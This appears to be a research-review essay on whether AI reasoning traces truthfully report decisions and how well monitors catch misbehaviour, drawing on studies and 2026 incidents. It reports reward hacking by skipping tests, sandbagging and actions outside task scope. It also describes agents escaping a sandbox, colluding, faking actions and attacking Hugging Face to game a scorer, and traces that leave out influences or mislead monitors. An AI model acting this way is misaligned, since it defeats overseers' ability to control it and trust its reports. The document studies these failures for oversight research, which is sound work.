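*a*\* = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, *s*\*ₖ₊₁, …, *s*\*ₙ)

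where *q* is the question and the starred steps are ones that the model writes afresh after the edit. If the tester left the old later steps in place, they would still state the original conclusion, and the model could copy it from there, as many of Garcia's models copied the last line.

For the third test, she rewrites the trace to make the same point in other words, such as "The customer has proof of purchase that meets the rule, so the shop should pay." This version leaves out the word "receipt" and the phrase "claim approved." She can also keep the words and move a line.

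The table shows what the agent should do in each case. It is derived here from the definitions of the two failures, not taken from a study, and it assumes that a single fact determines what the agent does.

| What produced the payment | Delete the receipt from the prompt | Delete the nine years from the prompt | Keep the real basis but cancel its support | Reverse the reason stated in the trace | Reword the trace |
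|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt, weighed (faithful, sound) | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses, if it relies on its trace | Pays |
| The nine years, weighed (misreport, sound) | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| The receipt, as a trigger (faithful, deviant) | Refuses | Pays | Pays | Pays | May refuse |
| The nine years, as a trigger (misreport, deviant) | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays | May refuse |

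The two deletions identify the basis of the decision, and comparing that basis with the trace shows whether the trace misreports it. Cancelling the support shows whether the decision was soundly formed, and rewording the trace can confirm that the decision depended on a particular phrase. Reversing the stated reason changes the decision only in the first row. That test alone may show that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the report or in how the decision was formed.

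Most of the hint experiments used only deletion, so they can reveal an omission but can't show whether the model treated the hint as evidence.

### Editing a stated reason

Editing one step in a real trace usually leaves the answer unchanged, which can have several explanations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model can often recover the necessary information from other steps.

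The model may also notice the edit and reject it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. They added wrong steps, false mathematical facts or paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the models nearly always recovered when they continued. After a false claim about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. A tester who compared only the final answers would class this model with one that ignores its trace, so she also has to read the continuation. A careful refund agent that meets "The receipt is invalid" may check the prompt, find a valid receipt and pay, so the first row of the table carries a condition.

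A changed answer can also mislead. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented words and asked it to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down each result. They had built the chains, so they knew which final answer should follow if any one step had come out differently. When they replaced the result in the text of a step and let the model continue, it gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They then left the text alone and replaced only the model's activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had come out differently. The model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they made the replacement at a random position.

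Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how far answers depend on stated steps. A model may re-read an altered line even if it would not have used the original. The gap between text edits and activation replacement was 20 percentage points on the easiest chains and 7 on the longest. Some of that gap may come from the activation method, because even replacing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended much less on its stated steps as the chains grew, with the activation rate falling from 68% at two links to 30% at six.

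They worked out in advance what answer the edit should lead to, and any tester could do the same. If the model gives exactly that answer, the content of the step mattered, but any other answer may only mean that the edit disrupted its reasoning.

### What the common metrics measure

Researchers often turn tests like these into a single "faithfulness" score, but not all of these scores measure whether the report is true. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses four such scores. For one, called "filler tokens", a tester replaces the entire trace with dots and counts how often the answer changes. More frequent changes count as greater faithfulness.

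The refund agent with the stock phrase would score well on this metric, because removing the trace would also remove the phrase. An agent that settled the claim as soon as it saw the receipt, and then truthfully wrote that the receipt was the reason, would score zero. The metric measures how necessary the trace is, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the basis given in the trace is the right one.

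Testing a faithfulness metric requires explanations whose faithfulness is known independently of the metric. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes creating them by editing a model's stored knowledge. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher, and it does so because it has stored that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her singing is faithful, while one that cites her album sales is not. The metric's "diagnosticity" is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva's 2026 meta-evaluation of such metrics is titled *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*.

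### Rewording a trace

Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the start of each reasoning trace while keeping its content the same. The models being tested then solved fewer problems, though still most of them. Rewording did more consistent harm than planting errors, so the effect of a trace doesn't depend only on its content.

The rewriting seems to have caused this by removing expressions of doubt. In untouched traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. After a rewrite, about 8% did, and the models continued in the same confident style and often stopped much sooner. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration helped them recover, especially when the alteration had led them to an unrelated topic.

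"Wait" isn't evidence for any answer, so its effect comes from wording rather than reasons. This still differs from the refund agent's failure, because "Wait" prompts the model to check its work, and the result of that check depends on the facts of the problem. A stock phrase pushes the model toward one answer whatever the facts are. The tester should therefore look at the direction of the change. If rewording makes an agent slightly worse at every kind of claim, the agent has probably lost a useful habit. If the agent stops paying only when the rewording drops "claim approved", the phrase was producing the payments.

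The tester also needs to know how much a harmless rewording changes accuracy. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) rewrote traces in a shorter and a longer form with the same facts, operations and intermediate results. They hid the numbers so that the model could not copy an answer. The longer form typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the gain depended on how well the rewriting was done. So a change of that size is not a sign of deviance.

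Rewritten traces are also unlike what the model would have written. In a pilot check on 335 of the longer rewrites, the first token was never one the model would have produced. To avoid this problem, Wang and Reid sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and paired a short trace with a long one that followed the same plan. In these pairs, the extra length made almost no difference for most reasoning models. A tester of the refund agent could similarly collect traces that give the same reason in the agent's own varied words, and check whether the payments depend on the reason or the phrase.

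### Counting influences that traces leave out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, turn the deletion test into a measurement. They ask a model the same question many times, with and without one fact, which they call an attribute, and count how often it gives a chosen target answer, such as the correct diagnosis. Let *p*₁₁ be the share of runs with the target answer when the prompt contains the attribute, and *p*₀₁ the share when it does not. The model writes a trace in both conditions. The total effect of the attribute is

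TE = *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁

Some of the runs with the attribute would have reached the target answer without it. To estimate the share that would not have, Bürger and colleagues use a quantity from epidemiology called the excess fraction:

R = TE / *p*₁₁

(R is zero if the total effect is negative.) A judge model then reads the traces that reached the target answer and finds the articulation rate, which is the share that use the attribute in their reasoning. If the traces reported the influence every time it occurred, this rate would be at least as high as R. The monitorability score compares the two:

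M = min(1, articulation rate / R)

In an invented case, a model diagnoses one patient 1,000 times from a record that states her sex and 1,000 times from a record that does not. It is right 600 times with her sex stated and 420 times without. So *p*₁₁ is 0.60, *p*₀₁ is 0.42, TE is 0.18, and R is 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30. At least 180 of the 600 correct diagnoses depended on her sex. If 18 of the 600 traces (3%) state this influence, M is 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10.

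R is a minimum because deletion misses influences that have a backup, such as Larry's wish for a haircut. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on a laboratory value in every run and always reaches the right diagnosis with it. Without the value, the model still reaches the right diagnosis half the time from other evidence. R is then 0.5, although the value influenced every diagnosis.

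The score also assumes that an attribute with a sizeable effect is one of the key factors that a good trace should mention. But an attribute might change the decision in a few close cases without mattering much. To make this less likely, Bürger and colleagues excluded any attribute with an estimated total effect of 8 percentage points or less. They used one batch of 1,000 traces to select the attributes and a separate batch to score them. Using the same traces for both would have favoured attributes whose effects looked large by chance, making the scores too low.

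Their judge distinguished repeating an attribute from using it. Many traces open by summarizing the patient's record, and "a 61-year-old male" in such a summary did not count as use. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge's labels matched theirs 93% to 95% of the time.

### Four levels of necessity

Defenders of monitoring often argue that a trace omits influences only when the model doesn't need the trace. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures came from models that could have answered at once and wrote a justification afterwards, and that a trace becomes monitorable when the model needs it. Bürger and colleagues find this too coarse, because a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not for the factor the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels. The last uses the term "forward pass", which means one run through the model's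 layers, producing one token.

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example, where the factor is a patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single forward pass. |
| 2 | Processing the factor | Age subtly biases the working throughout, and cannot act on the answer separately. |
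| 3.*m* | Processing the factor, with at least *m* forward passes in a row devoted mainly to it | The model has to reason at length about the patient's age. |

Each level includes the requirements of the ones before it. A tester can check for level 1 by making the model answer without writing a trace. Bürger and colleagues counted a trace as necessary if the model, when given the attribute but not allowed to reason, gave the target answer with probability below 1%.

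The levels apply to misconduct in the same way. In a coding example from the paper, a model needs its trace to understand a hard task and to see that it cannot solve the task honestly. If the cheat is simple, such as writing the expected test results directly into the program, the model can decide on it without further reasoning. The trace is then necessary for the output, but the plan to cheat may never appear in it. If the cheat is complicated enough to need its own planning, the case is at level 3.*m*.

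### Sex and thyroid disease

Bürger and colleagues chose tasks that models do much better with a reasoning trace: diagnosing one of ten thyroid conditions, diagnosing one of 48 illnesses from an interview, and guessing which of 14 sports an Olympic athlete competed in. Their main results are for Qwen3-8B.

Of the 22 attributes in the thyroid records, two stood out: the patient's sex and whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Among correct responses for which the trace was necessary, sex influenced at least 19% and the thyroxine query at least 24%. These influences were almost never mentioned in the traces, and M was close to zero for both. The influence of sex and age was also clearly underreported in the traces for the 48 illnesses.

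Bürger and colleagues also ran the familiar hint experiment as a check. Qwen3-8B could pick the hinted answer without a reasoning trace, so its omissions fell at level 0. Two smaller models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-4B, sometimes needed a trace to reach the hinted answer and still did not mention the hint in it. The objection that a model copying a hint has nothing to write down does not apply to those cases.

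The thyroid results so far establish only level 1. The model might have worked through the laboratory values in its trace and added the patient's sex at the end, in one forward pass. To test this, the researchers took traces the model had written for records that omitted the patient's sex. In each trace, they found the point of commitment, after which the model's forced answer no longer changed. They then added the patient's sex to the record, kept the trace's words and activations unchanged, and read the model's answer at that point. The model therefore had only one forward pass in which to use the new information.

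This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. The figures rose to about 8% and 22% when the researchers froze only the words of the trace and let the model recompute its activations. If the model had added the attribute at the end, the direct effect should have been about as large as the total effect, so most of the influence must have acted earlier, while the model was working out its answer. That puts these cases at level 2 or above, although the test covered only one of the ten conditions and 13 or 14 patients for each attribute.

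So the model needed its reasoning, and the patient's sex affected the diagnosis through that reasoning, but the traces didn't report it. As in nudged reasoning, the steps may well have helped produce the diagnosis, even though an unreported factor shaped them.

Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at level 3.*m* once *m* is large enough. Duzan and Cooper Stickland came close to testing this with scattered chains of facts that the models needed written reasoning to connect. The monitor still missed about half of the shifts. The chains may have been too short, or a few unpleasant facts near the airline's name may have swayed the models without their connecting the whole chain. If neither explanation holds, the expectation is too optimistic.

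### When an unreported influence is good evidence

The thyroid traces misreport the basis of the diagnosis by leaving part of it out. This omission does not show that the diagnosis was deviantly formed, because a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues suggest three ways the attribute may have influenced the answer. It may have subtly biased the reasoning toward an answer, the model may have reasoned about it internally without writing this down, or the model may have used it implicitly. For implicit use, they give the example of a laboratory value whose normal range might differ between men and women. A doctor who compares a man's result with the range for men and writes "normal" has used his sex as evidence. She reached her diagnosis properly, though her note leaves this step out. If the model did the same, its decision was sound but its report was incomplete.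 The decision would be deviantly formed only if the mention of sex shifted the diagnosis in a way unrelated to what sex indicates about thyroid disease.

Unlike deletion, adding facts that make the patient's sex irrelevant as evidence could separate these possibilities. A tester might add to the record that the laboratory uses the same normal ranges for both sexes. If the effect of sex then disappears, the model was probably using it to choose a range. If the effect remains, sex may still be evidence for another reason, such as one condition being more common in women. The tester can remove that evidence too, by stating how common each condition is among patients like this one. An influence that survives every such change begins to look like a trigger.

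The researchers only compared "a 61-year-old male" with a record that didn't give the patient's sex. The tester could also replace "male" with "female". If both words moved the diagnosis in the same direction, the model would be responding to the presence of a word rather than its meaning.

The thyroxine query is harder to defend as evidence. The record shows separately whether the patient takes thyroxine, and in the published sample records, the entry for the query records only that there is none. Deleting that sentence seems to remove very little information. The query may help rule out the diagnoses for patients who take replacement hormone, so its influence could still be sound. But a tester looking for deviance should examine it before the other attribute.

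### Results for many traces, not for one

The score detects only omissions. The method gives a minimum for how often an attribute mattered, but it can't show that an attribute did not matter. A model that claimed in every trace to have relied on all 22 attributes would therefore get a perfect score.

The experiments took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which limited the researchers to models of at most 31 billion parameters. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the misconduct that safety monitors look for. A model has no reason to hide a patient's sex, and might treat it differently from an aim that its training has penalized.

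The method also cannot identify which traces left the influence out. In one trace for a 61-year-old man, Qwen3-8B classified his total T4 level of 114 as normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism. When the researchers removed his sex from the record, it labeled the same level "a bit low" and diagnosed primary hypothyroidism. It used the same label and made the same wrong diagnosis when they restored his sex and deleted his age, so the first two traces do not establish that the model chooses its normal range by sex.

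Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, any of these answers might have come out differently with nothing changed. Fixing the random choices does not help, since a small change in the prompt can still change the rest of the trace. Bürger and colleagues point out that comparing single runs could even lead to opposite verdicts on two identical traces, so they make claims only about large numbers of traces. A hospital could use their method to learn that the model had used the patient's sex without saying so in a fifth of its correct thyroid diagnoses, but not whether it had done so for a particular patient.

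## Does catching bad actions at run time depend on either property?

A shop that runs the refund agent may care only about stopping bad payments before the money leaves, not about how the agent decides. It cannot run each claim a thousand times first, so a run-time monitor has only one trace and one action to go on. Researchers who favour such monitors can reply that the monitor needs only something in the text that accompanies bad actions more often than good ones, even when the reasoning is misreported or the decision is deviantly formed.

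### A signal can be false and still useful

Suppose the thieving agent never mentions the account it wants to pay, but falsely writes that the claim involves "exceptional circumstances" whenever it pays that account. The trace is a misreport, but if that phrase seldom appears in traces for honest refunds, a monitor that flags it will stop most of the thefts.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can add a valuable layer of safety even if it doesn't fully represent the model's reasoning. Even when a model doesn't need its trace, it tends to write one, which can expose misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, though they don't consider this tendency robust. They add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the operator can easily ask the model for another attempt.

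Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, explain why the signal should accompany the action. Suppose a coding agent writes that a task looks hard and that it will try to skip some of the tests. Given that text, cheating is probably a more natural continuation than an honest solution:

p(cheat | trace) > p(honest solution | trace)

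On this account, the trace reveals the cheating partly because it helps to cause it.

### Monitors that read traces and monitors that read only actions

Baker and colleagues tested such a monitor while OpenAI was training a reasoning model to write code that passed a set of tests. The model had found two ways to cheat: ending the program before all the tests had run, or raising an error that caused the tests to be skipped. A simple text search could detect both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could check their monitors against its results. They compared two monitors built on GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one being trained. One monitor received only the model's actions and outputs, and the other also received its reasoning trace.

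| Monitor | Catches early exits | Catches skipped tests | Catches both kinds, combined | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column probably understates both monitors' performance. They were told to look for any kind of cheating, but a flag counted as correct only if it matched one of the two known tricks.

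This large advantage did not require anyone to show that the traces were complete. But the model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat, so the result mostly applies to cases like the thieving agent that states its aim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) limits the result to the models, tasks and forms of cheating that Baker and colleagues tested, and warns that an advantage over reading actions "does not turn exposed reasoning into ground truth".

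Guan and colleagues at OpenAI later built a broader set of tests. In some, they planted influences such as hints. In others, they asked the monitor to identify the steps the model took or to say whether its output had a property such as cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, restates their main findings. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that tasks that need written reasoning are also easier to monitor. But Puduppully and colleagues caution that a monitor can read a trace the model needed and still see the wrong derivation.

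### A jury that had the right answer

A signal is useful only to a monitor that can interpret it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using 200 tasks in which an open-weight model had to determine whether a piece of code had a security flaw, what kind it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A jury of three OpenAI models rated the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer.

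On 59 held-out tasks, the jury's ratings of DeepSeek-14B's analyses matched the human ratings 42% of the time. A rule that rated every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The gap is only about six tasks, so it doesn't show that the jury was worse than the rule, but the jury also matched less often than the rule on the two larger models. Across all three models, the jury called only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses incorrect, and it gave the middle rating more than twice as often as the human raters did. When it had to quote evidence from the code, it became too harsh and rated almost nothing correct.

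In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program underestimate the text's length and write past the end of its memory. The claim is wrong because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it stop at the same null character. All the jurors accepted the claim, but two human experts rejected the analysis.

Unfaithful traces can't explain these failures, because the jury could compare each analysis with the reference answer whether or not the trace showed how the model had reached it. The task was also feasible, since a second expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the first. The jury judged the content poorly. Judging content is harder than spotting a sentence in which a model proposes to cheat, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. But the jury passed a coherent argument with a false central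 claim, which is worrying for anyone who relies on monitors to catch bad reasoning.

### A perfect score that didn't need the trace

In their second study, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option. They chose 11 cases where the hint had changed the answer and 11 where it had not. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 received the question, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and classified all 22 cases correctly.

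But every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every unchanged case in the correct one, so a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. This test therefore can't show whether the monitor made good use of the trace. This is why *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists five conditions for trace monitoring to be worthwhile, one of which is that it improves on reading actions alone.

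The monitor's success also revealed little about how the hint worked. Li and colleagues tried seven times to find a specific place in the model where they could reverse the hint's effect, and failed each time. Their methods may have been inadequate, or the effect may be spread across the network. A team that only wants to catch answers swayed by hints could still use the monitor.

Detection rates can also mislead because some answers that match a hint would have been the same without it. Flagging more of those answers raises a monitor's detection rate without making it better at finding the hint's effects. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore proposes "causal recall", which counts only outcomes that would not have occurred without the influence.

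### What a misreport costs the monitor

Suppose the agent pays because the receipt is valid but writes about the customer's loyalty. A monitor that looks for improper payments will probably flag the claim. Somebody then spends a few minutes checking the receipt, finds it valid and lets the payment through, so the misreport causes a short delay but no improper payment.

The few minutes it takes to check each false alarm can add up when real misconduct is rare. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour. If misleading traces had caused a false alarm on 1% of those tasks, reviewers would have had about 540 more flags to check.

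There is little evidence of how often misreports cause such false alarms in practice. Accurate reports can evidently cause them too. OpenAI found clean runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, that looked suspicious to a monitor because their traces, which seem to have been true, mentioned shortcuts such as hacks that the model had tried and then undone.

The more serious worry is that an agent whose trace misreports a harmless decision could also misreport a harmful one. If it can pay a refund because of a receipt but cite loyalty, it can presumably also pay one because of a favoured bank account but cite a receipt. The monitor would then see an ordinary refund. The phrase "exceptional circumstances" exposed the thieving agent only because honest refunds did not contain it, and a false account made of ordinary reasons would give the monitor no such signal.

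Some of Astra's results come close to this, although they don't show that it intended to hide anything. In two of OpenAI's tests, the experimenters added information that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that information. The influence was harder for the monitor to detect than it had been with GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the two models' traces were equally long.

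One of those two tests, on health questions involving a patient's opinion, also supports the case for practical monitoring. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that read only the answers performed better. An overseer can therefore still have a signal when the trace contains a misreport, provided she also looks beyond the trace.

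### True reasons can reassure

A deviantly formed decision poses a different problem, because the trace may already be complete. When the agent with the stock phrase pays for the coat from the sale, it truthfully cites the valid receipt and leaves out no incriminating thought. A monitor that checks whether the stated reason is true and normally sufficient will let the claim through.

A monitor that compares the payment with the shop's rule will catch a wrong payment without the trace. Before the sale, every payment was correct, so neither monitor had anything to catch. After several bad refunds, the shop might notice that "claim approved" tends to appear in them and start flagging it. Deviant decisions can become monitorable in the practical sense this way, but the shop has to learn the signal from failures it has already found by other means.

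Nobody seems to have measured how often run-time monitors pass decisions of this kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related problem when it gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and examined whether it stayed within their intended scope. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope in every trace but still often attacked simulated targets outside it. A monitor that treated discussion of scope as evidence of restraint would have been wrong in those cases. But the decisions may not have been deviant, because Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated and may have treated this as a reason to go ahead.

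Reading the trace can even make a monitor worse, as Howe and Carroll found with a small monitor and motivated reasoning. Another AISI simulation, described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), provides a larger example. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

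This is the opposite of what Baker and colleagues found. According to Exame, OpenAI's report on the test gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. Plausible arguments in the traces may have persuaded the monitor, but it was also closely related to the model it was judging, and AISI warns that such models may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only the company's own models to process full traces, so there is no comparison with an unrelated monitor. The result shows that access to a trace doesn't automatically help, but it isn't enough to attribute the failures to misreports or deviant decisions.

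### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models. On Guan and colleagues' tests, for most trace lengths, a monitor that read only Astra's traces did worse than one that read GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that read both traces and actions also generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

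Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces, but it persisted on a few tests, including the two where Astra gave reasons that looked independent. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, though part of that improvement came from errors they had made on the predecessor.

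Astra also relies less on its trace. AISI found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. As models come to do more without writing, Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity will cover fewer tasks, and monitors will depend more on a model's habit of writing out its reasoning.

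That habit is also easier to change in Astra. When OpenAI instructed models to follow rules about how they wrote their traces, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of its traces of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can shape its trace on request, an overseer has less reason to assume that it couldn't write a misleading one, though it won't necessarily do so.

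OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings about Astra's ability to escape monitors came largely from tests in which the company told it to. It also reports that Astra respects security restrictions more often than its predecessor, and treats monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's own good behaviour. These points fairly qualify the risk of deliberate evasion, but they don't explain the decline in the ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to hide anything.

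Other developers have reported similar concerns. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites Anthropic's concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, and Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its traces remain legible and informative. The companies use different tests, most of them private, so these statements don't show whose models are easiest to monitor. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from the institute's own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

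The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without a written trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" Transformer, which allows more reasoning between written tokens, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further.

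Run-time monitors still catch conspicuous actions. OpenAI's current system first applies probes to a model's activations, then has other models review its reasoning and tool use, and sends serious cases to people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face. When another model got onto the live internet during training in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

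A sandbox escape is visible in the record of actions, so these successes don't show how much the reasoning traces contributed. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts. Actions are much less informative when a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, because an intentional failure can look the same as a genuine one. A true account of the model's decision would distinguish the two, but OpenAI's tests suggest that the company could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

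## Which other safety uses need a true report, and which need a properly formed decision?

A monitor that only has to stop bad refunds can work even from a false sentence, but the shop may also have other uses for the agent's traces. After a theft, it will want to know why the agent paid. It may then try to persuade the agent not to pay again, predict next month's payments, or convince an insurer that the agent is safe. In each case, the shop draws a conclusion about the agent from the reasons in its trace, and a misreport or a deviantly formed decision can make that conclusion wrong.

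### Investigating an incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way in. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

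The traces suggest that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how they would be scored, rather than for answers. They had already worked out how to compute their flags. But they believed that a "causal" scorer, as they called it, would read the record of their actions and reject even a correct flag if they hadn't obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the computed flag would have earned full marks.

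To study motives more systematically, METR had AI models read the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The models found an interest in the scorer in 97 traces, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. They labeled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive of about 60 agents. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

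This use of traces needs a true report but not a properly formed decision. If the agents joined for some other reason and merely wrote about the scorer, the finding is wrong. But if the thought of the scorer set off the attack in the way that the thought of a receipt sets off the stock phrase, the investigators would still be right to say that the agents acted because of the scorer.

The researchers mostly checked the records rather than the reasons. They picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had sent each one. They found it for 93 and traced another six to a particular agent or its script, so their data covered nearly all the agents involved. They also found that agents had faked actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent noted in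 its reasoning that the spoof had worked, so the reasoning was more reliable here than the record of its actions.

A search for agents that planned to doctor their own reasoning found none. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this from training, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

There is little sign that the agents staged their reasoning, but the models in the hint experiments may not have been staging anything either when they left out the professor. To find omissions like theirs, an investigator has to remove a suspected influence and run the agent again. One suspected influence is the example of the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, and one agent's reasoning includes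 the words "task impossible, peers doing it". To test this influence, an investigator could have shown new agents the same discoveries without telling them that hundreds of others were taking part. The researchers could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Indirect evidence supports the traces. They are incriminating, since agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. The agents' conduct also fits what they wrote, since most of their joint activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into ways of fooling the evaluation.

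The finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from people has weaker support, because it holds only if the traces would have mentioned such thoughts. One agent labelled a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository "isolated diagnostics", and METR thinks the agent chose that phrase to look innocuous. If the agent chose it to fool a human reader, it had that reader in mind, whether or not its trace mentions one. The researchers acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger examples.

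A full investigation would also cover questions that even a true report cannot answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent would have done worse in different circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced its behaviour. An agent can truthfully give its reason for an attack without knowing what in its training made that reason persuasive. Both questions were outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

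### Testing for a motive

An evaluator who suspects that a model failed a test on purpose has a similar problem. In the same incident, for example, some agents gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others, such as crashing the program they were supposed to break into, hoping that an easier version would replace it. One agent with a very large remaining budget considered ending its run early to send back information about the scorer. It wrote that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero" and concluded "Sacrifice rational."

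Scores alone would show only that such an agent had failed a hacking task, and a reader might conclude that it lacked the skill. The trace shows that it was willing to fail. It was wrong to expect failure, since OpenAI would have accepted the flag it could compute. If the trace had instead described an honest attempt, the evaluator would have misjudged the agent's abilities, so this use also needs a true report.

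Whether an evaluation needs a properly formed decision depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a model writes in its trace that a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, and then does badly. It may have chosen wrong answers to avoid being restricted, or the thought may have taken up space it needed for the problems, much as the climber's wish unnerved him. In both cases the thought caused the failure and the trace reports it, but only in the first did the model fail on purpose.

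An evaluator who only wants to know whether the score understates the model's ability can ignore whether the model failed on purpose or was derailed by the subject, because the score understates its ability either way. She does need to distinguish the two if she wants to know whether the model is willing to deceive her. She could run the test again and tell the model that a *low* score will lead to restrictions. A model that was failing on purpose should now do its best, while one that was derailed by the subject may fail again.

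### Correcting a model by changing its reasons

An overseer who knows why an agent acts as it does may try to change its mind. If the refund agent pays for sale goods because it believes the shop still refunds them, she can tell it about the new rule. This works only if the agent's decisions respond to what its reasons support. The agent with the stock phrase would still pay for the coat. The shop could stop it by hiding every receipt, but that would also stop the good refunds and would not change the agent's mind.

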